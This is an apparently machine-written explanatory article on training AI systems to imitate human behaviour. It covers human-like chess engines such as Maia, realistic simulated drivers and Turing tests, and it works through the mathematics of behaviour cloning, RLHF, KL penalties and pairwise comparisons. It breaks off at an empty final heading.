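# Human-likeness as the training objective in games, driving and simulated characters

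## What it means to train a system to behave like people

Most artificial intelligence research aims to build systems that do a task well, but a smaller body of work aims to build systems that do it the way people do, mistakes included. Suppose a chess position offers a winning sacrifice that takes eight moves of calculation to see, and a natural-looking recapture that gives up the win. An ordinary chess engine should find the sacrifice. An engine meant to play like a person rated 1500 should usually recapture, because most such players would.

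*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes a change in the question for computer chess, from "What move should be played?" to "What move will a human at this skill level play?" Ratings measure skill, and the mean rating on Lichess, a free chess site, was 1525 when the paper was written, so a player rated 1500 was about average.

Weakening a chess engine makes it easier to beat but does not make it play like a person. Chess sites have long offered beatable opponents by limiting how many moves ahead a strong engine can search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested such versions of Stockfish, the computer world champion at the time, and found that the strongest versions best predicted human moves at almost every skill level, including the moves of fairly weak players.

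Human-like opponents are useful for practice because learners gain more from exploiting mistakes that real opponents make. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) adds two other uses, tutoring and modelling how players improve.

Developers of automated cars have a more pressing reason to want human-like behaviour, because they test their software in simulated traffic and the results are reliable only if the other drivers behave realistically. Some simulations replay recorded traffic, but a replayed car can't react to the car being tested, and will hit it from behind if it brakes earlier than the original car did. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replay makes other drivers look far more aggressive than they are, while simulated drivers that follow hand-written rules give way too readily. A developer who relies on either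 method will misjudge how safe the software is.

When a system is meant to behave like a person, what would normally count as good performance can be a defect. Game designers want characters that pass for people, or at least make the kinds of mistakes people make, because an enemy who never misses a shot is no fun to fight. Researchers increasingly use language models as stand-ins for people. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists simulated survey respondents and reruns of behavioural experiments among the uses. A company might also test a support chatbot on simulated customers. If those customers are always patient and explain their problem clearly, the chatbot will look better than it is.

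### Demonstrations and comparisons

Training adjusts a *policy*, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. In chess, the situation is the position on the board, perhaps with the players' ratings and the last few moves, and the actions are the legal moves. For the position above, a policy might give 55% to the recapture, 20% to a cautious retreat, 2% to the sacrifice and the remainder to all other moves. The *human distribution* is the set of probabilities with which a stated population takes each action in a situation. The population needs to be stated because grandmasters and 1500-rated players would choose very differently in this position.

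A *demonstration* is a record of what a person did in a given situation, used as training data. The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which trains the policy to predict the recorded action from the recorded situation. For example, a policy network receives a position from a real game and assigns a probability to each possible move. The training program then calculates the *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the move the player made. The loss is about 1.39 if that probability was 25%, and about 0.69 if it was 50%. The program adjusts the network slightly to reduce this loss. Over millions of positions, this pushes the network's probabilities towards the frequencies with which people choose each move.

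Language-model developers also rely heavily on another kind of human data, the *pairwise comparison*, in which a person looks at two behaviours and picks one, usually the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how to train a modern neural network this way. Their judges watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the clip closer to a stated goal. A second network, the *reward model*, learned from these choices to give each behaviour a score. As with chess ratings, the difference between two scores predicts how often a judge will pick one clip over the other. The paper's formula predicts that judges will pick a clip scoring two points higher about 88% of the time.

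The policy is then trained by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. It acts, the reward model scores its actions, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The judges then assess new clips, and the cycle repeats. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

Chatbot training usually starts with demonstrations, which are example answers. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and reinforcement learning trains the model to raise scores based on those comparisons. During this last stage, a penalty discourages the model from moving too far from the *reference model*, which is the model as it was when the stage began. The demonstrations therefore serve mostly as a starting point that the comparisons are supposed to improve on.

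The usual argument for training on comparisons is that people can often recognise a good result that they could not produce. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of human judgements about which of two attempts looked more like a backflip. Anyone can make that judgement, even though it is hard to demonstrate a backflip in a body unlike one's own or to write a formula that rewards a backflip and nothing else. Similarly, a reader might be able to tell which of two explanations of a tax rule is clearer without being able to write either.

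The skill of a cloned policy also depends on the skill of the people it copies, whereas a policy trained on comparisons can become better at the task than any of its judges.

This argument assumes that somebody has a result in mind and that the human data are evidence about it. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), which combined both kinds of data, makes the assumption explicit by saying that a person has an intention for the task and communicates it through demonstrations and preferences. On that view, a clumsy demonstration is a noisy message. If a player falls into a pit while trying to clear a level, a good learner should work out that they meant to clear it.

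### Why human-likeness seems to reverse the argument

If the goal is to behave as people behave, human mistakes such as falling into a pit are no longer noise in the data. Any move a 1500-rated chess player makes is a correct example of how 1500-rated players play, even leaving a queen where the opponent can take it for free. The demonstrator only has to belong to the right population, and usually nobody has to ask for demonstrations, because people produce them in everyday life. By 2020, Lichess had recorded every move of more than a billion games played by its users.

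The judge also has a harder job than before. Suppose a chess coach is shown the recapture and the retreat from the earlier position and asked which is more like a 1500-rated player. Players at that level make both moves, so to answer well the coach has to know roughly how often they make each. Few people know such frequencies, even for their own habits. Even perfect answers would not be enough, because a policy that always recaptured might win most of its comparisons and still be a poor copy of a population that recaptures 55% of the time.

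Asking the judge which behaviour is *better* makes things worse, because people do not approve of everything they do. Yuan and colleagues note, for example, that people may like a patient and thorough assistant but write short, informal or incomplete answers to the same questions themselves. They found that training on preferences can make a model less like people even when people wrote and judged all the answers.

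*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 pairs of language models predicted about 10,000 real decisions by people playing bargaining and similar games over several rounds. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and an "aligned" version of it that had gone through further training such as RLHF. The base model predicted people's decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. People bluff and bear grudges in these games, and the aligned models seemed to predict more acceptable conduct.

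That result is weaker evidence against comparisons than it may look, because the further training usually included example answers as well as preferences, and the experiment cannot show that the preferences alone caused the loss. The result also reversed in simpler settings: when people played a textbook game only once, the aligned models predicted them better, by about four to one. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people's behaviour in such games is closer to what theory recommends. If so, a bias towards sensible conduct would do little harm to a model's predictions there.

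The claim that ordinary behaviour is always a correct example needs qualifying, because the record of that behaviour can be wrong. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse found collisions in Waymo's driving data that almost certainly never happened and came from labelling errors. A single record also shows only one of the things a person might have done. Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* notes that the same person might make a different move on meeting the same position again.

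A more serious problem is that recordings cover only the situations people got themselves into. Few human drivers have wandered halfway onto the pavement, so a simulated driver that does so may have almost nothing to copy. A judge watching that car can see that something is wrong without any statistics. Judges may therefore be good at spotting gross faults even if they are bad at estimating how often behaviours occur.

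### Matching a population, imitating a person, seeming human

Part of the difficulty is that "human-like" covers several goals, and a system can reach one of them while missing the others.

The first aim is to match a population. Montali and colleagues define realistic simulated traffic as traffic that matches the actual distribution of what happens on real roads. Nobody can write that distribution down, but every recording is a sample from it. Cornelisse uses the phrase "blending in" for much the same idea, meaning driving that is statistically consistent with human driving. Matching a population includes making errors at the rate people make them, so a simulated driver misses the target if it never cuts anyone up or if it does so at every junction.

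Imitating one person is a different task from imitating a group, because individuals are more consistent. A general version of Maia, a chess engine trained on human games, was fitted to players of a given rating, then trained further on single players' games to make personal versions. The general version predicted about 50% of moves, and some of the personal versions reached 65%, according to Microsoft Research. The personal versions could also be used to identify which of 400 players had played a set of ten games. The version that best predicted the moves was the one trained on that player 86% of the time. For players with fewer than 10,000 games on record, the general version often predicted moves better than the personal one.

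A policy can match a population's overall behavior without resembling anyone in it, a limitation that Yuan and colleagues acknowledge in their own measurements. In a town where half the drivers always stop fully at stop signs and the other half always roll through, a policy that flips a coin at each sign would match the town's average but drive like none of its residents. The remedy is to let the policy see what the driver did at earlier signs. The same recordings would then teach it to keep stopping or keep rolling through, whichever it did first. What a policy learns from demonstrations therefore depends on how much of the past counts as part of the "situation".

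The remaining goal is to seem human to an observer, which is what the Turing test measures. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges exchanged text messages with a person and a language model at once for five minutes, then said which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5, a model from OpenAI, 73% of the time when it was instructed to act as an introverted young person who uses slang, and 36% of the time without that persona.

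The 73% is higher than a perfect imitation would score. If a model behaved exactly like the people in the experiment, judges could only guess, and would choose it half the time. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a speaker fits the judge's idea of a human being, and an invented character can fit that idea better than the real person it is compared with. They add that some real people also come across as more human than others. Still, a developer who trained a model to win more of these contests would at some point be training it to talk less like people.

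The choice between these goals depends on the use. Simulated traffic for testing cars has to match a population of drivers. Someone preparing for a match against a known opponent wants a system that reproduces that opponent's habits, including the blunders. For a game character, the player's impression may be all that matters. When the impression is the goal, a judge's verdict is the target, and recordings of real people are only indirect evidence of what will convince. When the goal is to match a population or an individual, the recordings show the behavior directly, and a judge can only guess at it.

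By this reasoning, comparisons should add little for systems that copy a population or a person, at least where recordings are plentiful. But policies have to act in situations that no recording covers, and experiments are needed to show how much human judgement can help them there. It is not yet known which kinds of human-likeness only demonstrations can specify.

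## What recorded behaviour specifies and what comparisons specify

Demonstrations and comparisons would specify different things even if judges made no mistakes. For example, suppose that in some chess position, people at a given rating play move A 60% of the time, move B 30% and move C 10%. The goal is a policy that plays the moves with the same probabilities.

### Why log loss picks out the human distribution

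A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 has a log loss of 0.22 when the person plays A, 1.90 when they play B and 3.00 when they play C. The average, weighted by how often people play each move, is about 1.00.

In general, write p(x) for the probability that a person plays move x, and q(x) for the probability that the policy gives to that move. The expected log loss then splits into two parts:

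−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The first term on the right is the *entropy* of the human distribution, which measures how unpredictable people are in this position. It is 0.90 here and doesn't depend on the policy. The second term is the *KL divergence* of the policy from the human distribution, which is about 0.10 for the policy above. It can't be negative, because ln t never exceeds t − 1, and substituting t = q(x)/p(x) shows that the sum is at least zero. It equals zero only when the policy matches the human distribution exactly, so no other policy reaches the lowest expected log loss.

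Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines the term for forecasters, who get the best expected score only by reporting the distribution they believe in. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states the same result for language models trained on example answers, where the optimum is the distribution the answers came from.

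Nobody knows the entropy of human play in a real position, so a developer can't tell from a log loss of 1.00 alone how far a policy is from human play. But the entropy is the same for every policy tested on the same games, so if one policy's log loss is 0.05 lower than another's, its KL divergence from human play is also 0.05 lower.

The result also concerns averages over many people, but most middlegame positions occur in only one recorded game. A network therefore has to estimate move frequencies by treating similar positions alike, which it can do well or badly. Log loss sets the target, but it doesn't guarantee that a given network trained on a given set of games will reach it.

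### Why agreement rewards the wrong policy

An obvious way to score an imitator is to count how often it makes the same move as a person. Suppose people play A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. An imitator that always plays A will match a randomly chosen player 60% of the time. A perfect imitator, which samples its moves from the human distribution, will match only 46% of the time, because both play A with probability 0.36, B with probability 0.09 and C with probability 0.01.

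| Probabilities of A, B and C | Agreement when the policy samples its moves | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 60% | infinite |
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 53% | 1.00 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (people) | 46% | 0.90 |
| one third each | 33% | 1.10 |

Expected agreement is Σ p(x) q(x), so moving any of the policy's probability from B or C to A raises it. Log loss, by contrast, penalises the policy heavily for neglecting rare moves. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the KL divergence grows without limit as a model's probability for something in the data falls to zero. A policy that always plays A therefore has infinite log loss, because people sometimes play B.

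Chess researchers usually report move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a model's most probable move is the one the person played. The first three policies in the table each score 60%, because A is the most probable move in all three. The measure can show that a model's top move is the most common one, but not whether its probabilities for the other moves are right.

### Why a fixed reward leads to a single move

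Agreement is a simple case of a reward. Each move's score is its frequency among people, and the policy's expected reward is the average score of the moves it plays. That average can't be higher than the highest score, so always playing the top-scoring move is an optimal policy.

No fixed set of scores makes the human 60–30–10 mixture the only optimum. The mixture is optimal only if A, B and C have the same score, because otherwise the policy could do better by dropping the lowest-scoring option. But if all three have the same score, every mixture of them is optimal, including always playing C.

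Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if one text has the highest reward, the optimal language model produces that text every time. They stress that this problem is separate from faulty rewards or poor exploration, because it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible text.

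Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, prove a more general version for tasks with many steps. Every fixed reward has an optimal policy that never acts at random, but for some goals, such as acting as unpredictably as possible, no such policy is optimal. The paper places several imitation methods in the same broad family of goals, which score a policy by its whole pattern of behaviour instead of adding up a score for each action.

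Reinforcement learning can still reach such goals if the reward changes during training. Zahavy and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the policy and a second player that sets the rewards. In the chess example, the second player would raise the reward for B whenever the policy played B too rarely. The average of the policies produced during training converges on the goal, even if no single policy meets it.

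*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) examines how policies come to produce a narrower range of outcomes during training. The size of each update depends on how often the policy already produces an outcome, so when several outcomes are equally good, the policy increasingly favours the ones it already produces most often. On a grid with several equally good destinations, policies trained with GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models, ended up going mostly to one of them.

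Their remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. The policy should then produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards, so rewards of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would give the human distribution in the chess example. This cut the distance from the intended distribution about ninefold on a two-dimensional grid, but by less than a third on a four-dimensional one. The remedy is consistent with the argument about fixed rewards, because the divided reward changes with the policy.

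### What a KL penalty changes

The usual formula for turning a reward model's scores into predicted choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If r(x) is the score of behaviour x, the probability that a judge picks x over y is

exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))]

Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predicted choices. If the judge picks A over B two times out of three, A's score must be ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than B's.

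The penalty for departing from the reference model is a number β times the KL divergence of the policy from that model, and training maximises the reward minus the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy for this combined objective gives each move x a probability proportional to

reference(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

Dividing by the total over all moves makes the probabilities add up to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the combined objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence of the policy from this distribution, so the objective is highest when the policy matches the distribution. A large β keeps the policy near the reference model. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy approaches the one that maximises reward alone.

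With a penalty, a mixture of moves can be the only optimum, and every move that has some probability in the reference model keeps some. Sinha and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they call collapse inevitable whatever regularisation a developer adds. Their observation that a penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse, and needs careful tuning, is more defensible. Whether the resulting mixture matches the human one depends on what the judges compared and what question they answered.

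### Asking which move is more typical

Suppose a judge sees two moves and says which is more typical of players at a given rating, and she picks each move in proportion to how often those players play it. If they play A twice as often as B, and B three times as often as C, she picks A over B two times out of three and B over C three times out of four. Psychologists call this pattern the Luce choice rule.

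The Bradley–Terry scores that fit her answers are the logarithms of the human probabilities: −0.51 for A, −1.20 for B and −2.30 for C. A policy that maximises this reward alone will always play A.

A penalty makes the result less extreme but still wrong. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, show that training on such a judge's answers with a penalty gives a policy proportional to reference(x) × p(x)^(1/β). If the reference model is already a perfect imitator and β is 1, each human probability is squared and then divided by the total of the squares. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

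Training has therefore made a perfect imitator worse, even though the judge knew the human frequencies and answered faithfully, because the reference model already contained those frequencies and the reward applied them a second time. A larger β does less damage. With β at 4, the result is about 0.65, 0.28 and 0.07. A smaller β, or another round of training from the new policy, brings the result closer to always playing A. The method also worsens a policy that already favours A too much. With β at 1, it changes 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 to about 0.91, 0.08 and 0.01.

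The dependence on the reference model also causes problems with ordinary preferences. If judges split evenly between two answers but the reference model gives one of them 99% of the time, the trained model will still give it 99% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse" and reports it in experiments with two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

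Small preferences also become large differences in behaviour. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two synonyms. People have no strong preference between them, and their answers vary more or less at random, but the optimal policy may use one word nearly all the time. By the formula above, if the reference model uses both words equally often, a 60–40 split in people's preferences becomes about 98–2 when β is 0.1. This is a serious fault in a system meant to write as people write, because it should reproduce the random variation too.

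Developers do see this kind of narrowing. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) collects several reports that reinforcement learning made language models' outputs less varied, and notes that this can be useful or harmful depending on the task. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained a model to write stories that a judge would prefer to human ones. The model won more comparisons, but its stories became less varied and less like the human stories in tone and style. The judge during training was another language model that was asked which story was better, so the experiment is evidence about training on comparisons of quality, not comparisons of typicality.

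### Asking which move a person made

Now suppose each pair contains one move by a person and one by the model, in the same position, and an ideal judge always identifies the human one. The model plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05.

In a thousand pairs, the person plays A and the model plays B about 90 times (0.6 × 0.15), and the person plays B and the model plays A about 240 times (0.3 × 0.8). So when the judge has to choose between A and B, the right answer is B 73% of the time. People play A twice as often as B, but the model plays A more than five times as often as B, so the A in such a pair is more likely to have come from the model.

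The same calculation works for any two moves. The probability that x is the human one is

p(x)q(y) / [p(x)q(y) + p(y)q(x)]

Dividing the top and bottom by q(x)q(y) turns this into the Bradley–Terry formula with exp(r(x)) equal to p(x)/q(x). The reward is therefore the log of the human probability divided by the model's. It is negative for A, which the model plays more often than humans do (a ratio of 0.75), and positive for B and C, which it plays half as often as humans do (a ratio of 2).

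Using this reward in the penalised objective, with the same model as the reference, gives a policy proportional to q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)]^(1/β). When β is 1, the q(x) terms cancel and leave p(x), the human distribution. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* describes a reward of this kind as a correction, because it is positive for what the model does too rarely and negative for what it does too often.

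Getting the human distribution exactly requires the right penalty:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| no penalty | 0 | any share | the remainder |

With β at 2, the policy only partly corrects the old model's mistakes. With β at 0.5, it overcorrects, and B becomes the most common move. Without a penalty, it never plays A, because the reward reflects the old model's mistakes and stays the same after the new model has corrected them.

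A developer could collect fresh pairs from the new policy and train again, as *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) does. Its method, SPIN, pairs a human answer with the model's own answer to the same prompt, trains the model to distinguish between them, and repeats with the improved model. The paper derives the update given above and proves that training can stop when the model's distribution matches the human one.

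Repeating the process doesn't remove the need to choose β well. In the chess example, a second round with β at 0.5 would take the policy from 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16 back to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and further rounds would alternate between these two policies indefinitely. The SPIN paper recommends a larger penalty for stability as the model approaches the human distribution.

Wang and colleagues identify another source of instability. The model learns nothing from a pair of identical items, and in the chess example the person and the model make the same move in 53% of pairs. The SPIN model's average benchmark score peaked in the second round of training and then fell, which they attribute to pairs in which the model's answer had become too close to the human one. Long written answers are rarely identical, so this may be only part of the explanation. Their alternative method labels each item separately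 as human or model-made, as a discriminator does, and its optimum is also the human distribution.

Comparisons can therefore contain all the information needed to specify how people behave, but here they do so only because one item in each pair is a demonstration. No judge is needed, because whoever assembled the pairs already knows which move came from the game record, and SPIN uses those labels directly. A judge who saw only an A and a B would do worse than the labels, even if she knew all the frequencies. Her best guess at the recorded move would be B every time. Those answers would show that the model underplays B relative to A, but not by how much.

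Demonstrations can also be used to produce comparisons without being included in the pairs. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, Tian and Goel (2025) use a model to generate several versions of a traffic scene, then rank them by how closely they follow what the recorded drivers did.

This way of using recordings can favour typical behaviour too strongly. Suppose a chess model proposes A and B, and whichever matches the recorded move wins. Excluding games in which the person played C, A wins two times out of three. This is the same rate as with the judge of typicality, so training on these comparisons with β at 1 would again turn a perfect imitator into a model that plays A 78% of the time. Traffic is more complicated, and rewarding closeness may well improve a model that is still far from human driving, but using demonstrations to rank behaviours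 doesn't by itself make the human distribution the target.

All these results assume that the network can represent the target exactly. When it can't, log loss and penalised training lead to different compromises, because they measure the KL divergence in opposite directions. For example, a policy that plays A two thirds of the time and B one third keeps the human proportions of A and B but never plays C. Its log loss is infinite, but its divergence from the human distribution is only about 0.11 in the direction that penalised training uses. A limited network trained on log loss will therefore tend to spread its probability too widely, while one trained with a reward and a penalty may drop rare behaviour altogether. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the qualitative prediction that this narrowing gets worse as β shrinks, at least when the reward only marks outputs as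 valid or invalid.

### Learning a distribution from comparisons alone

A good reply to the claim that demonstrations are needed is that comparisons can also specify the whole human distribution. The judge of typicality answered in proportion to the true frequencies, so the distribution can be recovered from her answers. If, among three options, she picks A over B twice as often as B over A, and B over C three times as often as C over B, the probabilities must be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The failure in her case came from how training used the reward, and a developer can use it differently.

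Dumoulin and colleagues prove the general result that if a judge follows the Luce choice rule, the distribution behind her choices is exactly exp(r(x)), scaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A developer can use this distribution directly as the policy, without maximising reward. Penalised training would also produce it if β were 1 and the reference model played every move equally often, because the reference would then have no effect on the moves' relative frequencies.

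A test of the theorem used a simulated judge whose preferences had two separate peaks. The judge compared 32,768 pairs of numbers chosen evenly across a range, and the reward model recovered both peaks. The numbers were not sampled from the distribution that the reward model learned, so none of them served as a demonstration.

Far fewer comparisons may be enough. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2025) recovered complicated distributions from hundreds to thousands of answers by simulated experts, and used only 200 in one illustration. An earlier method, *Preferential Normalizing Flows* (2024), could also learn distributions from people's choices, but it did best when experts ranked several items at once. This research aims to write down what an expert believes, such as which settings will suit a piece of software, when the expert can't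 state the probabilities.

Comparisons can therefore supply this information without demonstrations, but only through the pattern of the judge's inconsistency, which is a fragile source. A judge who always picks the more common move will choose A over B and B over C. Her answers are more accurate than an inconsistent judge's, but they reveal only the order of the moves, and they would be the same if people played A, B and C 40%, 35% and 25% of the time.

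Judges between these extremes cause a subtler error. Suppose a judge picks A over B 80% of the time instead of 67%, and is correspondingly more decisive about the other pairs. A developer who assumes the Luce rule will infer probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and collecting more comparisons will not correct the mistake. Mikkola and colleagues acknowledge that a distribution can be recovered exactly only if both the form and the amount of noise in the judge's answers are known. Their method assumes the noise is known, although they also tested how well it works when that assumption is wrong.

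For written text, the Luce rule isn't a plausible account of how people choose. Each word in a text could have been different, so any particular long text is much less probable than a particular short one. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated a judge whose own distribution came from a model trained only on long sentences. Under the Luce rule, this judge preferred short sentences to long ones about 97% of the time. Adjusting for length solves that problem, but the developer has to guess the right adjustment.

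Combining comparisons from several judges can also produce a model that suits none of them. Dumoulin and colleagues imagine one person who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee, with no record of who gave which answer. A reward model that treats the answers as one person's learns to favour lukewarm coffee, which neither wants. Similarly, when half of the simulated judgements about text favoured short sentences and half favoured long ones, the trained model produced many sentences of medium length. Dumoulin and colleagues could separate the two judges in the coffee example without knowing who had answered, but the same approach failed on text. This matters for imitation because a population often contains distinct groups, and judges will tend to know different ones.

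Rare behaviour is hard to learn from comparisons too. Suppose that in some position people play A 60% of the time and leave their queen undefended once in a thousand games. A judge following the Luce rule should pick the blunder over A about once in 600 comparisons. Probably nobody's answers are calibrated that finely, and estimating the rate would take thousands of comparisons of the same two moves. A database of games records the blunder whenever it happens, so nobody has to know how common it is.

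Even if developers solved all these problems, they would learn the distribution of behaviour that the judge expects, which may differ from how people actually behave. A chess coach who has watched thousands of amateur games may have a fairly accurate picture of amateur play, and her comparisons could be valuable if nobody had kept the games. But if she believes that amateurs see more tactics than they do, a method that recovers her beliefs perfectly will also recover that error.

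## Chess engines that play like people

Chess has an enormous public record of human moves at every skill level, so it is a good test of how well training on demonstrations alone can produce human-like play.

### Why weakening a strong engine fails

Stockfish searches through possible sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to, and picks the move that leads to the best position it can force. If it can look only three moves ahead, it finds nearly every trick that takes three moves or fewer and misses most longer ones. People's mistakes don't follow a cutoff like that. A club player can overlook a simple threat to a bishop and, in the same game, find a five-move checkmate because the pattern is familiar.

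McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured how often Stockfish chose the same move as a human player. They used nine test sets of about 500,000 positions each, one for every 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, and tried 15 versions of Stockfish, which looked between one and 15 half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one player). These matched the human move 33% to 41% of the time, and even the weakest versions agreed more with strong players than with weak ones. An engine that played like an 1100-rated person would agree most with 1100-rated people. Versions limited to 11, 13 and 15 half-moves differed a good deal in strength but hardly at all in how often they matched people, so Stockfish evidently doesn't get better at chess the way people do.

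The study also tested Leela, an engine whose neural network learns by playing against itself. Leela can be weakened by using a copy of the network from early in its training. The best copy matched 46% of human moves, but no copy was aimed at a particular skill level. One copy, for example, matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

### Learning from games sorted by rating

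McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia in 2020 with the same kind of network as Leela, but trained it to predict people's moves. They sorted Lichess games by the players' ratings and trained nine networks, each on 12 million games from one rating band. In testing, they left out the first ten half-moves of each game, which many players know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock.

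Each Maia network predicted moves most accurately for players rated near those it was trained on, and less accurately for stronger or weaker players. No version of Stockfish or Leela had shown this pattern. The highest accuracies were about 53%. The lowest was 46%, when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, and that equalled the best result by Stockfish or Leela at any level. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting serious mistakes.

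Separate networks can contradict each other, however. They might predict that players rated 1300 and 1500 will find the right move in a position but that players rated 1400 will blunder. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that receives both players' ratings. The predicted probability of the correct move rose with every step up in rating in about 1% of positions for the original networks and 27% for Maia-2. A tutoring program needs this kind of consistency to show a player what people at the next level do differently.

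The opponent's rating affected the predicted move much less than the player's own. Changing the opponent's rating altered the prediction in up to 6% of positions, compared with up to 22% for the player's rating.

### How Maia-3 predicts a move

Monroe and colleagues published the current version, Maia-3, in May 2026. The program turns the board to the point of view of the player whose turn it is and represents each of the 64 squares with 96 numbers. Twelve of these show which piece is on the square, one for each type of piece on each side, and all twelve are zero if the square is empty. The other 84 give the same information for the seven previous positions.

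The program represents a player's rating by mixing two lists of 128 numbers learned in training, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000. A rating of 1500, for example, is 70% of the first list and 30% of the second. Each square receives one mixture for the player to move and another for the opponent, which brings its total to 352 numbers.

Eight layers then process the 64 lists. Each layer updates every square's list according to what is on the other squares, a process called *attention*. How strongly one square affects another depends partly on the pieces involved and partly on geometry, which the network computes separately for each position. A rook's square, for example, can be affected mainly by the squares a rook could reach from there. When Monroe and colleagues replaced this geometric component with more standard methods in a small version of the network, its accuracy fell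 by about 0.7 percentage points.

The network scores each of the 4,096 pairs of starting and destination squares, with extra scores for pawn promotions. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Training is ordinary behaviour cloning, except that the network also learns to predict who will win.

The training games were blitz games, in which each player typically has three to five minutes in total. Most Lichess players are near the middle of the rating scale, so the developers resampled the games to give every rating level about equal weight.

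### How well the models predict people

The standard test is a set of 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues assembled it for *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) to test their own model, Allie. Allie predicts the next move from all the moves of the game so far, much as a language model predicts the next word from the preceding text.

| Model | Move-matching accuracy | Parameters |
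|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | 355 million |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| Original Maia, nearest rating band | 51.6% | 92 million in nine networks |

The comparison puts Maia-2 at a slight disadvantage because it was trained on slower games than those in the test. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model not designed for chess, scored 53.7% when Zhang and colleagues gave it the moves as text.

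Accuracy depends only on the model's top move, so log loss is more informative. A version of Maia-3 with 5 million parameters had an accuracy of 55.4% and a log loss of 1.39, equivalent to giving the move played a 25% probability every time.

### What history and the clock add

Maia-2 received only the current position. In theory, a player needs almost nothing else to choose the best move, and Tang and colleagues expected earlier moves to have little effect on people's decisions. The effect turned out to be larger, because people follow plans, and their earlier moves reveal the plan and something about the player.

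When Monroe and colleagues trained the 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3 without past positions, its accuracy at predicting players' moves was 54.0%. Adding seven past positions raised it to 55.4%, and adding 31 brought no further gain. Past positions helped most with weaker players, whose moves are harder to predict from the current position alone.

*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports much larger effects. Otter is a small model that receives the last 20 half-moves, the share of a player's time that is left, and the time added after each move. Kumar S trained three versions and tested them on the same 1.1 million positions. The version given only the position and the ratings scored 47.61%. Adding the move history raised the score by 5.24 percentage points, and adding the clock raised it by another 2.38, to 55.23%.

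These figures can't be compared with those in the table above, because Otter's test used slower games, gave equal weight to 11 rating bands and included the opening moves. Including the openings matters because history and the clock together raised accuracy by 12.63 points in the first ten half-moves, against 6.51 in the middle of the game. Otter's basic version was also about six points less accurate than Tang and colleagues reported for Maia-2, which doesn't use history or the clock either. History may therefore have made up for weaknesses that a better network wouldn't have had.

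The evidence on the clock is weaker. Monroe and colleagues leave out moves made with under 30 seconds remaining, when time pressure should matter most, so their results can't show how much clock information would help Maia-3. But it improved Otter's predictions by at least two points in every rating band, and a model of how people play in a hurry would probably need it.

### What limits accuracy

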